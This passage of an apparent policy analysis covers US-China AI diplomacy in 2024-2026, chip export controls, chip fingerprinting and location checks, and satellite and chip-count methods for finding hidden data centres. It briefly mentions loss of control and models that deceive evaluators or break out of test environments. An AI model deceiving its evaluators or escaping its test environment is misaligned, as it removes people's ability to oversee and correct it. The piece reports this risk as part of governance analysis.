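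Nobody knows those odds well. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports a warning from Xue Lan of Tsinghua University that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

Loss of control is the clearest candidate for the first table, because a system that escapes its developers' control would probably harm their own country early on. Criminals and terrorists who misuse AI also threaten both states. Zhao expects cooperation to be most practical on incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups. He also notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document, lists models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. But a state that restrains itself is still exposed to an accident in its rival's laboratory. If that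 exposure lowered the value of restraining alone from 1 to 0, each side would need to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would restrain itself, instead of just over half.

Competition to make military decisions faster looks more like the second table. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A commander who keeps a human in every decision may lose to one who does not. The race for the most capable models has a similar structure, at least for governments that think the accident risk is low. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". If governments hold those beliefs, a promise to slow down that nobody checks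 would be fragile, which is one reason some proposals for a slowdown include verification.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The best-known test of unchecked pledges came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft under normal circumstances. Bush also took strategic bombers off alert. He invited Moscow to respond but did not wait for an answer.

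Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines, take its own bombers off alert and stop nuclear tests for a year. Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended the pledges for Russia in January 1992. The governments signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

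The circumstances resembled those in the first table. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, which left many of the weapons without their military purpose. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and a stolen shell would have threatened Moscow at least as much as Washington. Bush's early, unconditional cuts also gave up weapons that a president planning a nuclear war in Europe would have wanted to keep.

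Both sides moved quickly. By the middle of 1992, the United States had brought home the weapons it had pledged to withdraw, and Russia had collected the Soviet tactical warheads from the other republics. The two countries had needed nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991. The United States took until 2003 to dismantle its last nuclear artillery shell.

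The American and Russian pledges removed thousands of weapons, but they gave neither government a way to settle disputes about the rest. Russia has said that it cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters, but outsiders could not confirm this because they did not know the starting number. Estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, so a cut of three quarters could have left anything from about 3,000 to 5,500. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill and created no obligations.

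### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The first substantive pledge came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

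The nuclear sentence fits the first table well, since neither government would want a software error to start a nuclear war. But the promise is narrow, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system would still be a human making the decision. The leaders did not rule out AI in the warning system, and they announced no way to check the promise they did make.

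AI returned to the US-China agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic bilateral framework. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. The two countries' leaders then met in Washington.

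The United States and China published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The next day, China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and placed the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts included a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

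Neither text defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that it might mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and he asked who would be at each end of the line. In October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The commentary argued that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise.

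The channel could be useful even though neither side can verify what the other tells it. Suppose an American company's agents accidentally break into a Chinese power company's network. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A denial alone would do little to reassure Beijing, because an attacker would issue one too. Washington could instead warn Beijing before the victim noticed, and give it the addresses the agents were using and a way to shut them out. Chinese engineers could check those details against their own network records, on their own computers. The warning would help them stop the intrusion, and it would also be evidence that the intrusion was accidental, because a deliberate attacker would lose its access by sending it.

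In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a further agreement.

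Bessent's statement can be read in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would leave minor actions to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. Confirming each attack in a campaign of 1,000 strikes would take 1,000 human decisions instead of one.

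VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major action.

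Little has been made public about the promised November round of the dialogue. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. In early December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had led the September talks, apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The 27 November session may have taken place quietly, but neither government is known to have announced a result.

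### Empty words, or the start of a procedure?

Sceptics can cite plenty of evidence. The November understanding commits neither government to a definition, a record or a deadline, and both kept competing as before. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also cites a report that he said both leaders want regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

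Defenders reply that regular meetings turn vague promises into procedures. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable. One precedent is the maritime safety agreement that China and the United States signed in 1998, under which military officers still meet to discuss how to prevent dangerous encounters. At the November 2026 session in Shanghai, they reviewed a year's implementation of their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

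The same precedent shows how a channel can fail. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The navies lost this forum at a time of high tension, which is when an AI incident channel would be most valuable. The governments should therefore agree in advance to keep such a channel open when other contacts stop.

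Unchecked pledges can also reveal intentions, sometimes through what a government leaves out when it describes them. In 2024 Beijing accepted a specific sentence about nuclear weapons. Two years later its public account omitted the broader military limit that Bessent described. The omission may only reflect the brevity of official summaries, but an American planner would be unwise to assume that China considers itself bound by Bessent's wording. Washington could learn more by asking Beijing to publish the limit Bessent described. A refusal would show that the two governments had agreed on less than his account suggests, but it would not prove bad faith.

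The case for these pledges is strongest for accidents. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. They could do this without trusting each other's chips, and each would have its own reasons to report accidents afterwards. But better definitions would not remove the incentive to secretly break a promise to forgo a military advantage.

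## When is it enough for one side to trust the other's chips?

A government that wants more than a promise can sometimes get it by offering something in return. For example, the United States could sell advanced chips to a state that agrees to let Washington track them. Such an asymmetric deal works even if only one party trusts the other's hardware. But one side carries most of the risk, and it will accept that only in exchange for something it badly wants.

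### Three kinds of bargain

In the simplest bargain, a buyer accepts the seller's trust anchor in return for chips. The buyer has to trust that the chips do not copy its data to the seller and that nobody can switch them off remotely. Inspection cannot rule out a hidden function, and the buyer bears nearly all of that risk. It can limit the damage by keeping its secrets off the chips or by disconnecting the chips from outside networks, but a disconnected chip also cannot report its location. The seller's risk is that a good laboratory might extract a chip's secret key and forge its reports, since the chips sit in the buyer's building.

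A supplier can avoid that risk by keeping the hardware and selling remote access. It can then measure how much computing each customer uses and end the service by closing the account. The customer is more exposed than a buyer would be, because it has to send its data and model weights to a machine the supplier controls, and the supplier can shut it out without a hidden switch. Confidential computing would protect the customer only if it trusted the supplier's anchor. The supplier still has to find out who its customer really is, which is harder when a company in a third country owns the data centre and rents it out.

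One party may also accept more inspection than it can demand, in return for money, technology or security. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. In an AI agreement, a state might let auditors count its chips, which doesn't require anyone to trust the chips. The inspected state would have to worry about what the auditors learned and about any equipment they left behind, which could hide a listening device or, if connected to the machines, a way to stop the machines. The promised benefits might also never arrive.

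Real deals often combine these forms, but none of them covers chips that the supplier neither sold nor inspected. In the earlier example of a training ceiling, about 7,900 unmonitored chips could reach the limit within a year. A country that makes its own chips could use them to do this, even if its imported chips reported their use accurately.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A seller's usual worry is that the buyer will pass the chips on to somebody else, so many proposals begin with location. A server sends the chip a question and times the answer. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so the chip can be no further from the server than

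r = ½ × t × 200 km,

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply after one millisecond therefore places the chip within 100 km. Beijing is roughly 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. The method is much less useful near a border. Shenzhen adjoins Hong Kong, and a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong could come from either city.

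The owner of a chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply therefore shows that the responding machine is close, which lets the seller confirm that a chip is where it should be. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has gone to a forbidden country, because the line may just be busy. The agreement has to treat a slow or missing reply as a failure by the buyer, and the seller needs a server it trusts near every approved site.

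Timing also does not show which machine replied, so existing designs have the chip sign its answer with the secret key in its trust anchor. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that someone with physical access might extract the key using focused ion beams or laser microscopes. The owner could then move the chip and leave a decoy at the approved site to sign in its place.

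### Recognising a chip without its key

In June 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a way to identify and roughly locate a chip without a key from its manufacturer. The researchers rented five graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, and ran a program on them that needed no special permissions. A GPU contains many small processors, and each takes a slightly different time to fetch data from different parts of memory. The program measured these times and combined them into a map that serves as the chip's fingerprint.

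The map was very stable during six hours at full load, with one chip's timings typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of an average fetch. The program could also distinguish types of chip. Nvidia's B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and fetching data from the far piece took 30 cycles longer. Timings from an older V100 showed no such division.

To locate the B200, the researchers used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. They discarded one probe that reported a physically impossible time. The nearest of the others got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. Together the probes placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. Accuracy fell where the probes were further away. The researchers could place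 a V100 only within 270 km of its declared site, and in a test in Sofia with 30 reference points they could not rule out Reykjavik.

The identity test compared two different products, which made it easier than the one a seller would face. A smuggler would more likely swap one chip for another of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports that a similar method told two L40 chips apart every time, although their average timings were almost identical. Tee and Happel tried a different fingerprint on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs. Their program also takes a random number that changes the fingerprint, so a cheater cannot record one answer and replay it. A real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands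 of chips, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

Combining a fingerprint with a distance check is harder because Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 580,000 km through fibre. A cheater who ran it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km.

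The June study has a related weakness. It timed replies from a network port on the host machine, not the fingerprint itself, which took about 2.5 seconds for a full B200. A cheater could therefore leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the timing signals, and forward the fingerprint program to the real chip in another country. The study argues that a decoy could not answer for the real chip because its map would be different, but here the real chip would produce the map. To prevent this, the seller would have to time the fingerprint, using a program whose running time it could predict to within about a millisecond and that the buyer could not speed up. The owner can also refuse to run the program or cut the power.

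Even so, fingerprints could make an asymmetric deal easier to accept. The seller would no longer depend on a key that the buyer might extract. The buyer could read the tracking program before running it, and the chip would need no extra tracking hardware. But the buyer would still have to trust the rest of the chip with its data.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The Gulf states have no comparable chip industry and have accepted American chips largely on American terms. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

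The UAE obtained much better terms in July 2026, when Washington let the UAE government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. These are reasons to trust the UAE as an ally, and they do not depend on what can be verified about the chips.

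The UAE took on a different risk in return. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received licence-free access only until 6 April 2027. After that, they would have to apply for approval or become American companies, a term the rule did not define. No other supplier yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm also need American approval. Washington could therefore stop the UAE's expansion by letting the exemption lapse, even if no chip contained a hidden switch.

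The dependence is partly mutual. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is building data centres in the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that building into America's computing network will give the Gulf more autonomy over time. These ties may give American companies a reason to defend the UAE's access, but they did not stop Washington from changing the terms of the July arrangement after about four months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

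### Washington's rules for chips and data centres

The United States may soon make tracking a general condition of sale. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for checking whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits", and gives the department up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner could remove anything incriminating before the auditors came. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by requiring visits at short notice.

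Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for American audits.

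The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

A location check would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it should be. The Commerce Department addressed this gap in the November rule that also affected the UAE. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to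 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach the example ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. A customer could try to reach it within a year by renting just under the limit from each of eleven data centres. But the rule counts linked data centres together, so the customer would have to hide either the links or its identity.

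The rule relies on customer records to prevent this. Exporters must ask data centres who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the Commerce Department will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because the rule requires no proof from the chips themselves, it is more vulnerable to a shell company that conceals its Chinese owner than to a forged attestation.

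### Why China turned the chips down

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a less powerful chip, to China. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. The regulator had some reason to ask, since Foster had proposed in May that Nvidia build tracking into its chips, as Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) points out.

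Nvidia immediately denied the charge. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that had a backdoor for the US government and was found by researchers to have serious weaknesses. He accepted monitoring software if the user knows about it and consents.

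This is a good argument against installing a backdoor, but it could not prove to Beijing that none existed. The company later weakened the reassurance further by requiring some foreign customers to accept tracking software. Those customers know about the software, but they can't get the chips without it.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government and national security work.

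Trump then allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and his administration set conditions in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them, including a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and independent testing in the United States. The testing may have reassured Washington, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because it gave Americans another chance to tamper with the chips before delivery.

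Chinese companies wanted H200s, but CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and did not explain why. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", which The Straits Times reports he connected with China's effort to build its own chips.

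Which American chips Beijing restricts, and for what uses, would depend on whether it mainly distrusts their security or wants to build up its own chip industry. If it mainly feared hidden functions, it would be strictest about sensitive work, regardless of how good the Chinese alternatives were. The warnings about government use of the H20 fit this explanation. If it mainly wanted to help its own industry, it would admit American chips only where Chinese ones fell short. The H200 limits fit this explanation better. Officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training, where Chinese chips have yet to match them, and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. A government worried mainly about leaks would be unlikely to make an exception for training, which puts a new model's weights and data on the suspect chips.

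Fear of a remote shutdown could also produce this split, since an interruption only delays a training run but immediately takes a running service offline. Beijing can fear dependence without suspecting a backdoor, because a buyer can lose its supply of chips. Washington banned the H200 and then allowed it, and Nvidia stopped shipments without explanation. The H200 evidence therefore points mainly to industrial policy and fear of dependence, while distrust of the hardware probably matters most for government and military work.

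### What makes a buyer accept

The UAE and China were choosing between similar American chips, but they had different alternatives. One can express the choice as a simple condition. A buyer accepts if

V − A > s × L,

where V is the value of the foreign chips, A is the value of the best alternative, s is the chance that the supplier will exploit the chips or cut off the supply, and L is the resulting loss.

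Suppose the foreign chips are worth 10, the alternative is worth 4, and the buyer sees a 10 percent chance of losing 30. The foreign chips add 6 and the expected loss is 3, so the buyer accepts. If domestic chips improve to 8, the foreign ones add only 2, and the buyer refuses. It might still use them for less sensitive work, where a betrayal would mean losing 10 and the expected loss would be only 1. The UAE's position resembles the first case. China is moving toward the second, and its restrictions are partly meant to speed this up.

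A buyer that would have to rewrite its software and rebuild its data centres to stop using the supplier's chips has more to lose from a cut-off. This gives it more reason to refuse the deal at the start, but also more reason to keep to the terms once it has accepted. The supplier can maintain this pressure by delivering in instalments. A buyer that receives 100,000 chips at once can expel the auditors the next day and keep every chip, whereas one that receives 25,000 a year for four years gives up 75,000 if it breaks the deal after the first delivery. Remote access gives the supplier even more leverage, because the customer never owns any chips.

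American policy limits what Washington can offer China. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would leave the older H200 as the best chip Washington could trade for tracking or inspection, and the H200 will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese chips improve.

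## What can a state learn about a rival's AI from outside?

A state that can't negotiate access to a rival's data centres can still photograph the buildings, count chips as they leave the factory, intercept messages and recruit spies, though it can learn only what the rival fails to hide.

### Limits that satellites could check

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from a distance.

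The United States and the Soviet Union relied on outside observation more openly in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspections. Each government would use its own "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment. A standing commission of both countries handled doubts about compliance.

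The negotiators limited objects that a satellite could count, such as missile silos. The interim agreement did not limit the warheads inside a missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile.

Even a visible breach could lead to years of argument. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so the location alone was suspicious. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit a violation until 1989.

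An AI agreement could copy the promise in the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements not to interfere with monitoring, and forbid states from jamming satellites or disguising cooling towers. But those agreements did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. A state that already puts data centres underground or in converted factories could claim the same exemption, so negotiators would have to agree in advance which kinds of construction count as concealment.

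### How large a site must be before it stands out

Analysts recognise an AI data centre in satellite pictures largely by its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public list of large sites. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidates through news and satellite imagery, then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from the pictures, permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images to independently check public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

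The amount of heat can be estimated from the number of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw 70 megawatts (MW) alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches. It allows up to 200 MW for newer, denser hardware. A round figure of 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, is therefore reasonable for current chips. At that rate, 10,000 chips draw 20 MW.

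Neither figure is unusual for industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and individual sites of up to 500 MW. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so 200 MW would run a fairly small smelter producing 125,000 tonnes a year.

| Chips | Power at 2 kW each | Typical cooling | Comparable user of electricity |
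|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 MW | Units like those on many shops and offices | One of millions of mid-sized commercial customers |
| 1,000 | 2 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital |
| 10,000 | 20 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | About a quarter of an average American cryptocurrency mine |
| 100,000 | 200 MW | The same, on a much larger scale | A small aluminium smelter |

A large data centre stands out because it uses so much power in so little space. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A data centre with 1,000 chips uses the kind of equipment found at hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

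The best published test of satellite detection supports this reasoning, but it is small. A computer program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Nobody had tried to hide these sites. The detection rate also does not measure false alarms. If a similar program searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to investigate.

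Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. But bitcoin mines and AI data centres both turn electricity into heat, so an observer could see that a building was running without knowing which of the two it was.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while an office uses less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also draw steady power, and to get the records the observer needs either the utility's cooperation or a spy inside it. An owner can also avoid the grid. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines for its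 Colossus 2 site in Memphis across the state border in Mississippi. The utility's records don't show the power these turbines generate, but the turbines are large enough for a satellite to photograph.

These limits matter because about 7,900 hidden chips could break the earlier training ceiling within a year. At 2 kW each, they would draw about 16 MW, just above the smallest site that Clymer's program could recognise. A cheater could divide them among eight 2 MW buildings, each too small for the program to recognise.

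More efficient chips make the problem worse because the same computing needs less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and supplies 237 MW to its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, the work of the 7,900 hidden chips would take about 3.5 MW, plus cooling.

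### Hiding a large site

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 chips on the seabed. The cluster would need 75 to 100 sealed pods, each drawing 2 MW. Cooling would be easy, and the heat would be hard to detect. Even 200 MW released into a current of 0.17 metres per second would warm the water by only about 0.3°C, which is within its natural variation. Microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within roughly 5 to 20 km. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so the observer would probably have to place the microphones inside the rival's waters. The observer would also have to distinguish the hum from the noise of ships and wind farms.

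Repairs are the main obstacle to such a site. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one every half hour, and many would need someone to unplug a part or clean an optical connector. The state could install a lot of spare equipment, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

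Construction would also expose the project. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. The ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can find those that switch theirs off. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can come and go and deliveries attract no attention. A mine or building might be easier to find once it was running, but the cheater could build there with much less risk of discovery. Observers would also have had less reason to look if the cheater finished the site before the agreement began.

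Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect observers to find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if they are not deliberately concealed. If a state hides its sites, they do not rule out undetected ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

### Counting chips

A state that can't find a rival's data centre may still notice that chips are unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips for this reason. Advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, may let many small data centres work as one large one. The chip supply chain is also narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker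 of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

The accounting resembles a bank balance:

hidden = made + imported − exported − retired − declared.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Suppose a state has made 600,000 chips and imported 500,000. It has exported 50,000, retired 100,000 and declared 950,000. The balance is zero, which suggests the state is hiding no chips.

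The balance is only as accurate as its parts. Suppose inspectors have counted the declared chips exactly, but the observer's other figures have typical errors of 30,000 for production, 40,000 for imports, 5,000 for exports and 10,000 for retirements. If the errors are independent, the combined error is

√(30,000² + 40,000² + 5,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 51,000 chips.

Even if the balance were zero, the observer could be 95 percent confident only that the hidden stock was below about 84,000 chips, more than ten times the 7,900 that could break the example ceiling. To rule out 7,900 hidden chips with the same confidence, the observer would need a combined error of about 4,800 chips, or 0.4 percent of all the chips the state had acquired.

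Production is difficult to estimate this closely in a country that makes its own chips. A satellite can photograph a factory, and trade records may show how many silicon wafers it could process, but the yield, the share of chips that work, is a commercial secret. If a factory processes 20,000 wafers a year with room for 60 large chips on each, it produces 480,000 working chips at a yield of 40 percent and 600,000 at a yield of 50 percent.

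Imports are also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity, and none of it would appear in legal import records. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the rest of the estimate depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

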